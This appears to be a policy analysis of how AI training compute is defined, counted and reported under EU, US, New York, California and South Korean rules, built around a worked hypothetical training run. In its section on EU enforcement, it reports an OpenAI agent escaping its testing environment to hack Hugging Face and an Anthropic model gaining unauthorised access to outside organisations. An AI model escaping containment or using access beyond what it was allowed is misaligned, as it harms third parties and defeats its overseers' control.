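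H100-equivalents make it possible to add up very different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* used them to estimate a world total of more than 15 million across Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. A registry of large computing sites could use them in the same way.

But the definition of an H100-equivalent has already changed. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) based it on 16-bit speed. Epoch AI now uses 8-bit speed, or 16-bit speed for chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic. On the old basis, the 2,000 chips from the other vendor in the hypothetical run count as 1,000 H100-equivalents. If those chips lacked an 8-bit mode and a regulator compared their 16-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed, they would count as 500. A law that used the unit would have to specify the number format and the reference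 speed in its own text.

H100-equivalents are also an unreliable measure of the capacity to run finished models. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total 8-bit computing speed had grown only 2.6-fold.

The table shows the hypothetical run measured in each unit, assuming that the GPUs are as fast as H100s and that every chip runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 bits.

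| Unit | GPUs at 16 bits | GPUs at 8 bits | Good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.43 × 10²⁵ | Thresholds for models |
| TPP | 16,000 per GPU, 8,000 per other chip | The same | Export controls on chips |
| H100-equivalents | 4,000 | 4,000 | Comparing sites or national totals |
| Chip-hours | 7.2 million | 7.2 million | Checking use against bills |

### Which peak speed to use

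Operations are the right unit for models, but the hardware formula depends on a peak speed that usually comes from the vendor. Vendors do not all calculate peak speed the same way, and the biggest difference comes from sparsity.

Some chips can skip multiplications by zero. On Nvidia's chips, the developer must first set half of the parameters in every small group to zero, and the chip can then process the group about twice as fast. The "sparse" peak speed includes the skipped multiplications, while the "dense" peak speed is for work in which none are skipped. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) explains that some companies publish sparse figures, while Qualcomm usually publishes dense ones. It adds that sparsity tends to make models less accurate and takes extra effort in training. Qualcomm makes chips and has a commercial interest in this comparison, but the American export rule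 and Epoch AI also use dense figures.

If the hypothetical developer took a sparse peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s from the GPU's data sheet and kept 40% as the utilisation, it would report 1.24 × 10²⁵ operations for the GPUs. This is the same number as in the 8-bit example, but here it would be wrong because the chips did no extra work. The developer could get the right answer by measuring utilisation against the sparse peak, since 20% of 2 × 10¹⁵ equals 40% of 10¹⁵. A rule therefore needs to require developers to measure utilisation against the same peak they use in the calculation.

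For some processors, the vendor publishes no suitable figure for operations per second. *A Growing Yard*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes this point about the general-purpose processors (CPUs) that fall under American export controls. It asks the Bureau of Industry and Security to explain how companies should calculate the figure.

The 2026 export rule requires an independent check of vendors' claims. Before a shipment to China, a laboratory must test a sample of the chips and confirm their specifications, including TPP. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale. For compute reporting, a public table of dense peak speeds for each chip and number format would be much simpler and could be enough. The authority could fill it from data sheets and test only the chips whose figures looked doubtful. Developers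 would then no longer choose their own value for H, which would remove one source of disagreement.

### Work that the chip does twice

During the forward pass, the chips produce intermediate results, called activations, which they need again in the backward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and have the chips recalculate them later. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, they perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, a third more.

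The European Commission lets developers leave this recomputation out, which is sensible because the repeated work adds nothing to the model. If developers had to count it, one whose chips had less memory might report a third more compute than a competitor that trained an identical model.

The two formulas can give different results when there is recomputation. The model-based formula leaves it out automatically. The hardware formula leaves it out only if utilisation covers just the operations that the model needs. A developer that takes utilisation from counters on the chip will include the repeated work.

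The 40% and 35% in the hypothetical run cover only the operations the model needs. If the chips also repeated every forward pass, they would execute about 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations. That total is above the EU threshold, but the Commission's method excludes the repeated work and would put the run below it. Even with a perfectly secure counter on the chips, the authority would therefore need the developer's records to subtract the repeated work and determine whether the model had passed the threshold.

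### A definition that works on any chip

A rule can deal with all these problems in a short definition. Which activities count as training is a separate decision, so the text below leaves room for it. None of its terms requires a particular vendor's chip:

"Training compute" means the number of integer or floating-point additions and multiplications that training a model requires in the activities this rule covers.

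1. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Every operation counts equally, however many bits the numbers have.
2. Operations that a chip skips because a value is zero do not count. Nor do operations that it repeats only to save memory.
3. A developer may calculate the total from the model's design or from records of chip use. If it uses records of chip use, it must calculate the total separately for each type of chip and each number format, and add the results.
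4. Peak speed means the chip's speed for dense matrix arithmetic in the format used, as listed by the authority. For a chip that is not on the list, the developer must give a figure and its source. Utilisation means the operations counted under this definition as a share of what the chips could have performed at that peak speed.
5. The developer must report its best estimate, the method and the range in which it believes the true figure lies. The true figure must be within 30% of the estimate.

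## Deciding which computing counts towards a model

The 8.0 × 10²⁴ operations in the hypothetical run were all pre-training. Suppose the developer also used 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations to have an existing model write extra training examples, known as synthetic data, and then spent 1.2 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning. The total is about 1.07 × 10²⁵, just above the EU's threshold. If the synthetic data does not count, the total is 9.2 × 10²⁴, just below it. The chips and the arithmetic are the same in both cases, so whether the model crosses the threshold depends on which activities the rule includes.

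### The wording of the laws

New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) lists the same computing as California's SB 53: the original training run plus any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Neither law mentions synthetic data, failed experiments or models that help to train other models. Both use the phrase "shall include", so the list may not be complete, and a court could decide either way on synthetic data. South Korea's threshold applies to cumulative training compute, which suggests that later stages of training count but leaves unclear whether producing the training data does.

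The EU's position is clearer. Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, names synthetic data generation alongside pre-training and fine-tuning.

The hypothetical model is therefore above the threshold only in the EU. It has about a tenth of the operations needed to reach the thresholds in California, New York or South Korea, however their laws treat synthetic data. A run ten times as large would raise the same problem there, because it would total either 9.2 × 10²⁵ or 1.07 × 10²⁶ operations, depending on whether generating synthetic data counts.

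### The Commission's list

The general rule in the European Commission's guidelines is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, because they change the model's parameters. It also includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples the developer throws away. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed them to find the 10.

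The Commission lets developers leave out:

- synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data
- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave)
- research and failed experiments that contribute only through what people learned from them
- the training of a larger model from which the new model learned
- the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning.

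This broad count applies to the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. For the 10²³ figure that indicates a general-purpose model, only operations that directly contribute to changing the parameters count.

Some of these boundaries are easy to exploit. Discarded samples count, but failed experiments in generating synthetic data do not. If the hypothetical developer rejected entire batches that made up half of its synthetic data, it could call them failed experiments and report 9.95 × 10²⁴. A developer that did the same amount of computing but picked the best samples from every batch must report 1.07 × 10²⁵. The hypothetical developer might also get below the threshold by publishing its synthetic data, though competitors could then use it.

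### Where the JRC study disagrees

Heim and co-authors would count a computation only if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Generating most synthetic data fails both tests because a developer could use the data to train any model. They also argue that auditors would struggle to tell which model generated a dataset, and that a company that makes its own data should not have to report more computing than one that buys it. They acknowledge that recital 111 supports counting synthetic data generation. Under their definition, the hypothetical model's total stays at 9.2 × 10²⁴.

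Their second test matters most for reinforcement learning, because the training examples come from the model's own attempts. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, and training on it took about 10¹¹. A count limited to parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the operations.

They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor activities that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the authority asks about them. This saves paperwork for models far from the threshold, but 20% is a lot for a model close to it. The hypothetical developer's reinforcement learning, for example, is only 13% of the 9.2 × 10²⁴ that this definition covers.

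The two approaches also differ on some models built from other models. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10²⁵ operations each and joins them into one mixture of experts. The JRC study would count only the largest component, 10²⁵, because the combined model mostly reuses abilities that its parts already had. The Commission would count the compute behind all the combined parameters, 10²⁶. Heim and co-authors admit that counting only the largest component could let a developer hide operations by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, and say regulators may need to reconsider if that happens. The Commission's approach is safer for a first screen because a provider can contest the classification, whereas a model that stays below the threshold triggers no notification. The Commission would then have to learn of the model in some other way before it could designate it as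 a systemic risk.

The sources agree on merging, in which a developer averages the parameters of several models. Here the JRC study also adds up the compute, counting any shared starting point once. If a model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and two specialised versions of it each took another 2.5 × 10²⁴, a merger of those two versions would count as 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Seven accounting principles

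Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, are more worried about developers gaming the count. They criticise guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for leaving out discarded branches of development. They propose seven principles:

1. Count all the compute and technical costs of the project, including work that did not feed directly into the final model.
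2. Leave out the compute behind open models and data that the developer got free from others. A developer's own open releases should perhaps still count if they are recent, for example from the six months before development began. Otherwise it could publish a half-finished model and then leave that work out.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, provided that it does not also make the model more capable.
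4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are not available.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for each estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for compute and cost, either of which can trigger duties. Human-written data is expensive but uses no compute, while machine-written data is cheap but uses a lot, so a developer could shift between them to stay under a single threshold.
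7. Update the thresholds and accounting standards regularly.

The third principle conflicts with the JRC study, which warns against exempting safety training because the same techniques can also improve a model's capabilities. The Commission exempts safety tests but counts safety training. That seems right, because tests leave the model unchanged and are easier to identify. Counting safety training is also unlikely to discourage it, at least for now, because it can take very little compute. For Tülu 405B, an open model, the JRC study estimates that training on examples of preferred answers took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 1/80,000 of the compute used to train the original model.

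The table compares the three approaches.

| Activity | European Commission | Heim and co-authors | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts, except work done only for safety |
| Private synthetic data | Counts, with discarded samples | Counts only if it depends on the model's current state | Counts |
| Training a larger model to learn from | Does not count | Does not count | Counts, unless it is someone else's open model |
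| Training auxiliary models | Does not count | Usually does not count | Counts |
| Merged weights | Counts | Counts, with any shared base counted once | Counts, except others' open models |
| Mixtures built from trained models | All components count | Only the largest component counts | Counts, except others' open models |
| Failed experiments | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |
| Evaluations | Does not count | Does not count | Counts, except tests done only for safety |

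### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of the teacher model, R1.

Suppose training a teacher model with 400 billion parameters took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Generating 5 trillion tokens with it, at two operations per parameter per token, takes 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Training a student model with 60 billion parameters on that text takes another 1.8 × 10²⁴.

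The JRC study would count only the 1.8 × 10²⁴, because another developer could reuse the text. If the teacher supplied its probabilities for each possible next token, the study would also count the computing used to run the teacher, for a total of 5.8 × 10²⁴. The Commission's method gives 5.8 × 10²⁴ in both cases if the outputs are private. Casper and colleagues would add the computing used to train the teacher, for a total of about 1.26 × 10²⁶, which is above every threshold now in force.

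Rules that count either none or all of the teacher model's training compute towards the student model don't work well. If none of it counts, a very capable student can look like a small project. If all of it counts, a tiny student that runs on a phone has a higher total than almost any model trained from scratch.

New York nearly adopted a compromise. The original RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the student's compute cost more than $5 million. At the price used earlier, about $1.25 million per 10²⁴ operations, the student in the example would cost $2.3 million on its own or $7.3 million counting the teacher's writing. Only the second figure exceeds the threshold, so the bill would have needed to specify which to use. The final version follows California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New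 York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. That definition has no separate category for distilled models.

The fifth principle offers a better solution, in which the developer names the teacher in its itemised report and gives the teacher's training compute on a separate line, without adding it to the student's total. The authority would then know which small models were trained on the outputs of very large ones. If the teacher belonged to another company, the developer might know only what it had paid for the outputs, but under the fourth principle it could estimate the operations from the price.

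### Continuous training

Some developers may stop training models in separate runs and instead update one model indefinitely. The JRC study warns that compute would then build up with no clear start or end. A model that began with 6 × 10²⁴ operations and received another 4 × 10²³ every month would pass the EU threshold in the eleventh month, perhaps without any noticeable improvement in ability.

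Casper and colleagues' principles are less useful here. The first requires the developer to count the whole project but doesn't define when one project ends and the next begins. Casper and colleagues leave others to decide how to treat nearly identical models, though they suggest that lawmakers could regulate developers or families of models instead. Updating the threshold regularly would help a little, because a model that was changed only to keep it current might then stay below the threshold.

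The Commission gives a clearer answer, treating a model as beginning with its large pre-training run and including everything the same provider later does to it, even after release. The model's compute total therefore never falls. A developer can't reset it by starting a new model from the old weights, because the compute used to produce those weights counts towards the new model.

This still leaves a problem when development branches. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8.0 × 10²⁴ operations, then makes four specialised versions of it, using another 6 × 10²³ operations for each. The base and all four versions took 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations together, but only 8.6 × 10²⁴ contributed to each version. The Commission treats later development as part of one model but gives no method for adding up parallel branches. A rule could require a separate total for each released version, counting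 only the operations that contributed to it. This would also work for continuous training, since every release would have its own total.

### What hardware records cannot separate

Every exclusion depends on the developer being able to measure the excluded work. This is easy for an evaluation that runs as a separate job on its own chips. It is much harder when several activities share a chip, because whole-chip records do not show how much of the work went to each activity.

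In reinforcement learning, it can be hard to separate the computing that counts from the computing that doesn't. Developers often train a value function, an auxiliary model that predicts how well an answer will score, at the same time as the main model. The Commission does not count the value function's training. If that training used a third of the hypothetical developer's reinforcement learning compute, the correct total would be 1.03 × 10²⁵. But if both models ran on the same chips, the hardware records would show only the combined figure of 1.2 × 10²⁴ for that stage.

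The developer could work out the split from the size of each model and the amount of data, but the authority could not check it without seeing details that many companies keep secret. The developer could also run the value function on separate chips, but sending data between the two groups might slow training. Heim and co-authors therefore advise against excluding particular techniques. They also point out that hardware records usually capture all the computation, so the total can serve as a ceiling. A practical rule could count everything on the chips used for a training stage unless the developer documents a deduction, which a developer far from the threshold would probably not bother to do.

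Hardware records can also undercount the computing used for a model. If the developer bought its synthetic data or paid to use another company's model, that work ran on machines the developer does not control. Its own chip records could then be accurate and still leave out 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. An auditor would be more likely to find evidence of this work in the developer's invoices.

### When another company modifies the model

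Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the hypothetical model, that threshold is about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or $4.5 million of chip time at the earlier price. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. The new provider usually has to document only its own changes and training data. But if the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the new version is too, and its provider takes on all the duties for that class.

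The test applies only to companies acting independently of the original provider. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service, the Commission considers who controls the weights when it decides whether the customer or the provider made the modification.

A modifier that does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10²² for any other general-purpose model. For a model trained with 8.0 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the true total is 80 times the second figure. Companies that want others to build on their models therefore have a good reason to publish their training compute.

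The one-third test can also leave nobody responsible for reporting. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 8.0 × 10²⁴ operations and another adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The new version's total of 1.05 × 10²⁵ is over the threshold, but the first company stayed below it and the second added less than a third.

A third is also a high threshold for a modification. DeepSeek spent an estimated 20% of R1's compute on post-training, which is a quarter of the 80% spent on the base model. Another company could therefore have added R1's reasoning ability to the base model without becoming a provider under the test. The JRC study also cites a small model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. The Commission calls its test forward-looking and accepts that few modifications may meet it now.

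The American laws are harder to apply. Davis Wright Tremaine reads the New York law as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, but the law's treatment of fine-tuning is less clear. Both state laws define a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use" to train the model, which most naturally means that a company must itself use more than 10²⁶ operations. On that reading, a company that used 5 × 10²⁵ operations to modify a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ would exceed the EU's one-third threshold but would not become a frontier developer in California or New York.

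California's vetoed SB 1047 took another approach. According to a State Assembly analysis, it would have set a separate compute threshold for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. This would have been simpler for anyone modifying a model, because they would not have needed to know how much compute the original took. But it would not have closed the gap in the 8.0 × 10²⁴ example, because the original model was below the threshold.

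A rule could close that gap by also requiring a report from any company whose modification takes the combined total above the threshold. The company that added 2.5 × 10²⁴ would then have to report, but someone who made a small change to a model already above the threshold would not have to.

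## Reports from developers and when they are due

The hypothetical model took 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations by the European Commission's count, so its developer has to report it. A rule must also specify when the report is due, what it contains and what the authority does next. Two governments have worked out such a procedure in detail. The EU's is in force, but the American one was only proposed and never adopted.

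### The EU's two-week notice

The provider, the company that places the model on the EU market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model passes 10²⁵ operations or after it becomes known that the model will. Providers usually know before the model passes the threshold, because they plan large runs and reserve the chips in advance. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate total compute, including later stages, before they start pre-training. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring its actual and planned compute.

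Suppose the hypothetical developer generates its synthetic data in January 2027 and signs the contract for its GPUs on 15 February, for a pre-training run that starts on 1 March. If it already plans the reinforcement learning when it signs, it knows that the total will exceed 10²⁵ and must notify by 1 March. If it decides on reinforcement learning only on 30 April, after pre-training, the deadline is 14 May. If the reinforcement learning then starts on 3 May and lasts 23 days, the total passes 10²⁵ on about 11 May, so the Commission might hear of the model only after the model has crossed the threshold.

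Under the guidelines, the notice should give the estimated compute to two significant figures (here 1.1 × 10²⁵) and describe how the provider estimated it. The guidelines do not mention chip types, dates or sites.

A provider can include arguments in its notification that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class, for example forecasts of its test results. Its duties continue while the Commission considers these arguments. The Commission will not grant an exemption on the grounds that the provider has made the model safer, since it regards such a model as still posing the risks. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind that decision change substantially. A provider that fails to notify at all can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

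Smaller models leave a paper trail too. As Heim and co-authors explain in the JRC study, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes the compute used, the training time and the energy consumed, and give it to the AI Office on request. (Some open-source providers are exempt.)

### The American quarterly reports

To carry out Executive Order 14110, the Commerce Department began with a mandatory survey of large developers in January 2024. That September it proposed requiring regular reports from anyone who conducted a training run above 10²⁶ operations or planned one within six months (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal covered anyone located in the United States, as well as American citizens, permanent residents and companies, including the companies' foreign branches. Owners of large computing clusters would have a similar reporting duty.

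The procedure had four steps:

1. By 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, the company emails the Bureau of Industry and Security about the runs it plans for the next six months.
2. The bureau sends questions, and the company has 30 days to answer.
3. The company has 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to answer any follow-up question.
4. A company that has reported once and has nothing new confirms this every quarter. After seven such confirmations in a row, it can stop.

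For a project planned long in advance, this would have given the government far more warning than the EU's notice. But because the reporting dates were fixed, a company that decided on 15 February to start a run on 1 March would not have had to report it until 15 April, more than six weeks into a 60-day run. The bureau might not have had detailed answers until after the run ended.

The trigger was also ambiguous. It referred to a "training run", which the proposal defined as including both pre-training and fine-tuning, but the proposal did not specify whether a company had to add together the operations used in each. The company described earlier, which split 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations between three stages in three countries, could have argued that no single run exceeded 10²⁶.

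The proposal required the bureau to ask about training activities, security, safety test results and who held the model's weights. The list did not include the number of operations or the chips used, but it was open-ended, so the bureau could have asked about those too.

The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. That is about 330 hours for each of 15 companies, or roughly two months' work for one person. Much of that time would probably have been spent answering the questions about security and testing. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order.

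### Which laws ask for the number

| Rule | Must the developer report a compute figure? | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU notification, above 10²⁵ | Yes | Within two weeks of knowing that the model has passed or will pass the threshold |
| EU technical documentation, general-purpose models | Yes, if the AI Office asks | On request |
| Executive Order 14110 and the proposed quarterly reports (never final) | Not named for models, but the department could have asked | Every quarter, looking six months ahead |
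| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, South Korea AI Basic Act | No, compute only decides who is covered | No compute report |

New York's Department of Financial Services might be able to use its rule-making power to add a compute figure to developers' reports. This would add little work for developers, because a company near the threshold already has to calculate its total compute to find out whether the law applies to it.

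### Six possible moments

As a run approaches, the developer becomes more certain how much compute it will use, but the authority has less time to prepare. The JRC study lists six points at which a report could be due.

| Point | Usual timing | What the developer knows | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Rough model size and the most compute it could have | Very uncertain |
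| 2. Design of the model | 1–3 months before | Design, amount of data, preliminary plan | Still uncertain |
| 3. Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Design tested in smaller runs | Plans may change |
| 4. Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final set-up, with the chips reserved | Little time for the authority to prepare |
| 5. Start of training | First day | First measurements of actual use | The developer has already committed its money |
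| 6. End of training | After 2–6 months | The final total | Too late for prevention |

Heim and co-authors choose the fourth option. By then the developer has a reliable estimate but has not yet used most of the compute, and they argue that this is the earliest practical moment when it can be said to know the total. They would follow this notice with a fuller report when training ends and another when the model is final.

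The choice seems right for a conventional run, because training takes months and a regulator can prepare during that time, even with short warning. If a regulator needs four weeks to prepare its tests, notice on the first day of a two-month run still leaves time to spare. Earlier notice would matter mainly to an authority that wanted to intervene before training began.

Contesting the classification is harder this early because there is no model to test. The developer would have to rely on forecasts and comparisons with existing models.

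A rule should tie the deadline to an event rather than to a number of weeks before training. The JRC study gives different timings. Its table puts the commitment of resources at most two weeks before training, while its summary recommends a first notice three to four weeks before. A workable trigger would be the day the developer reserves chips for a run whose planned total compute, including later stages, exceeds the threshold. This is usually the day it signs the contract if it rents the chips, and the day its managers approve the allocation if it owns them.

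### When training never ends

This trigger works less well for a developer that keeps updating one model, because the developer may never make a single large commitment. Extensive post-training causes a similar problem because the developer already has a design and may need few experiments. The steps that would have given the authority notice then happen within a short time or not at all.

For continuous training, the JRC study suggests that the duty to report should begin when the developer commits to a programme that it expects to exceed the threshold within a set period. The length of that period strongly affects when the report is due. The model described earlier, which started with 6 × 10²⁴ operations and gained 4 × 10²³ a month, passes the EU threshold in its eleventh month. Its developer would report at the outset if the period were 12 months, but at the start of the fifth month if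 it were six.

A longer period gives more warning but more false alarms, because developers change their plans. Twelve months seems reasonable for a report that costs little to file and is easy to correct. If the report immediately triggered expensive duties, six months would be fairer.

When a second company continues training a model that another company started, the study proposes making the report due once it is reasonably certain that their combined compute will exceed the threshold. The second company can't judge this without knowing how much compute the first one used, which is another reason for developers to publish their figures.

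### A form that works for any chip

The EU's two items are too few for an authority to repeat the calculation. The JRC study lists what a developer should have ready at the fourth point, including the number and type of chips for each stage, expected utilisation, number format, method and planned duration. A developer can report most of this on a short form without describing the model's design.

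The first part has one line for each stage and type of chip. This is how the hypothetical developer might fill it in once training has ended:

| Stage | Chips | Dates in 2027 | Format | Utilisation | Operations | Site and host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 3,000 GPUs | 1–29 January | 16-bit | 20% | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | Finland, cloud company |
| Pre-training | 3,000 GPUs | 1 March–29 April | 16-bit | 40% | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | Finland, cloud company |
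| Pre-training | 2,000 of the other vendor's chips | 1 March–29 April | 16-bit | 35% | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | Finland, developer's own site |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,000 GPUs | 3–25 May | 16-bit | 20% | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Finland, cloud company |

The second part covers the model as a whole:

| Field | Answer |
|---|---|
| Developer, model and contact | Names and an address |
| Planned or final figures | Final; the developer filed planned figures on 1 March |
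| Best estimate of the total | 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Method | Records of chip use, calculated separately for each line |
| Range for the true figure | 9.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.18 × 10²⁵ |
| Work left out of the total | None |
| Other models that supplied training data | The developer's earlier model, trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations (not added) |

An official can check the arithmetic with the authority's table of peak speeds. On the first line, 3,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, running at 20% utilisation for 29 days, perform 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. If the developer switched to TPUs or Ascend chips, it would fill in the same fields with different entries.

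The range includes figures below the EU threshold. The developer still reports because its best estimate is above.

The form uses averages because a complete log would be unmanageable. According to Heim and co-authors, some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes with 100,000 accelerators. They suggest that regulators accept the average number of chips in use, average utilisation and total running time.

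They also want every developer to supply a second estimate based on the model's design. Because that estimate reveals more, the authority could request it only for totals near a threshold or for reports that look wrong.

The developer would file the same form twice, once with planned figures when it reserves the chips and again with final figures within two weeks after training ends. It would send a correction in between if its estimate changed by more than 30%, the margin of error the Commission already allows.

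### Moving the threshold

The number of these forms an authority receives depends on the threshold. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly known models that it estimated had taken at least 10²⁵ operations to train, and another 22 that it could not rule out. It did not count variants of the same base model separately. The number of such models must be higher now, since the largest developers have kept releasing bigger models.

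The list also shows how little outsiders know about training compute. Epoch AI gave no figure for eight of the 33 models. For many others it estimated compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model whose training compute is known to be 7.9 × 10²⁴, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold when the known figure is below it.

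Forecasts show rapid growth in the number of models above compute thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would keep the number low for only a few years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2030 figure is very uncertain, ranging from 61 if investment stalls to 528 if it booms.

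A fixed threshold is easy to plan around, but Heim and co-authors recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ and then adjusting it to keep pace with the most advanced models. They consider three ways to adjust it.

One option is to set the threshold by formula, for example at a tenth of the largest known training run. The largest on the mid-2025 list was xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10²⁵. Only six of the 25 models with estimates would have exceeded it. Without Grok-3, the largest run would have been 1.5 × 10²⁶ and the threshold 1.5 × 10²⁵. A single project would therefore have tripled the threshold for every other company, some of them perhaps halfway through training. A developer could also announce a huge run to raise the threshold for its other models.

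Reviews at set dates are more predictable, though developers can time their runs around them. If the largest runs keep growing at their recent rate, a threshold reviewed every six months has to allow for them to double in size between reviews. The authors prefer continuous assessment by a permanent body with its own technical staff, and they also suggest formal reviews twice a year. They want authorities to publish the expected range for the threshold in advance, because a run can take up to six months and could otherwise start under one threshold and finish under another.

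Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but doing so would bring in many old models of little interest. The study recommends using other legal tools first and lowering the threshold only as a last resort.

Most of this difficulty comes from using one threshold to trigger both reports and expensive duties. Thorough tests on 300 models would overwhelm almost any regulator, but 300 short forms would not. A rule could keep the reporting threshold at 10²⁵ for years and move only the threshold for testing and other safety duties. The forms would give the authority the data it needs to set that second threshold.

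### What EU enforcement has shown so far

The Commission used its new enforcement powers within weeks. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. It expected providers to have already checked whether their models were in the systemic-risk class and to have their documentation ready. Providers of models in that class received extra questions about their safety duties. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 recipients, with separate tracks for safety questions and for copyright and transparency questions.

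The best-known requests have little to do with compute. They came after an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The first months have shown that the AI Office can contact providers and demand documents, but have not tested whether it can catch a wrong or missing compute figure.

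The incidents did expose a gap that matters for compute reports. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and lawyers disagree on the answer. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer that trains a very large model for its own use can therefore argue that it never has to notify anyone. The American proposal avoided this problem because its duty applied to the training run, whether or not the company planned to sell the result. A rule meant to identify who is training large models should also apply to the training run.

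### The five tests applied to developer reports

Developer reports are strongest on availability, because developers can fill in every field on the form for any accelerator. They need to add a figure for peak speed only when the chip is missing from the authority's list.

Reports from developers can also draw on existing records. A developer can take chip numbers, dates and hosts from its invoices and job schedules. It has to log utilisation and number format during the run, but Heim and co-authors expect any major developer to track these closely because the computing is so expensive.

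The main weakness of these reports is that they are hard for outsiders to check. In the hypothetical run, the cloud company's records could confirm the chip-hours behind about 83% of the operations, but not the utilisation. For the chips the developer owns, the form contains only the developer's own claims, so an authority would have to look for other evidence.

The result is mostly good for secrecy and control. The form does not reveal the model's size or its data, and no foreign company has to supply a key or a signature. But a notice filed before training reveals a company's plans and where its chips are. The Commerce Department called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to store it.

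The authority needs few staff if it only reads forms, checks the arithmetic and follows up on odd answers. If it also wants to test the models, it needs far more people. How many depends on the threshold for testing, which it can set separately.

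## Reports from cloud providers about customers and their computing

Most of the hypothetical developer's chips belong to a cloud company, which could make its own report telling an authority who the customer is and how much computing the customer received. To establish identity, the company has to collect documents and look for hidden owners, and a determined customer may still fool it. It can take the amount of computing directly from its billing records.

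### The American proposal of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have made American cloud companies report both. It combined two presidential orders with different aims. President Trump's Executive Order 13984 of January 2021 dealt with hackers who rent American servers under false names. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added reports on foreign customers who train large AI models. Under the proposal, a cloud company would have to:

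1. Identify its customers. It would collect each customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the internet addresses used to log in. It would then verify the identity of foreign customers, and of any foreigner who controlled a customer or owned at least 25% of it. It would keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used.
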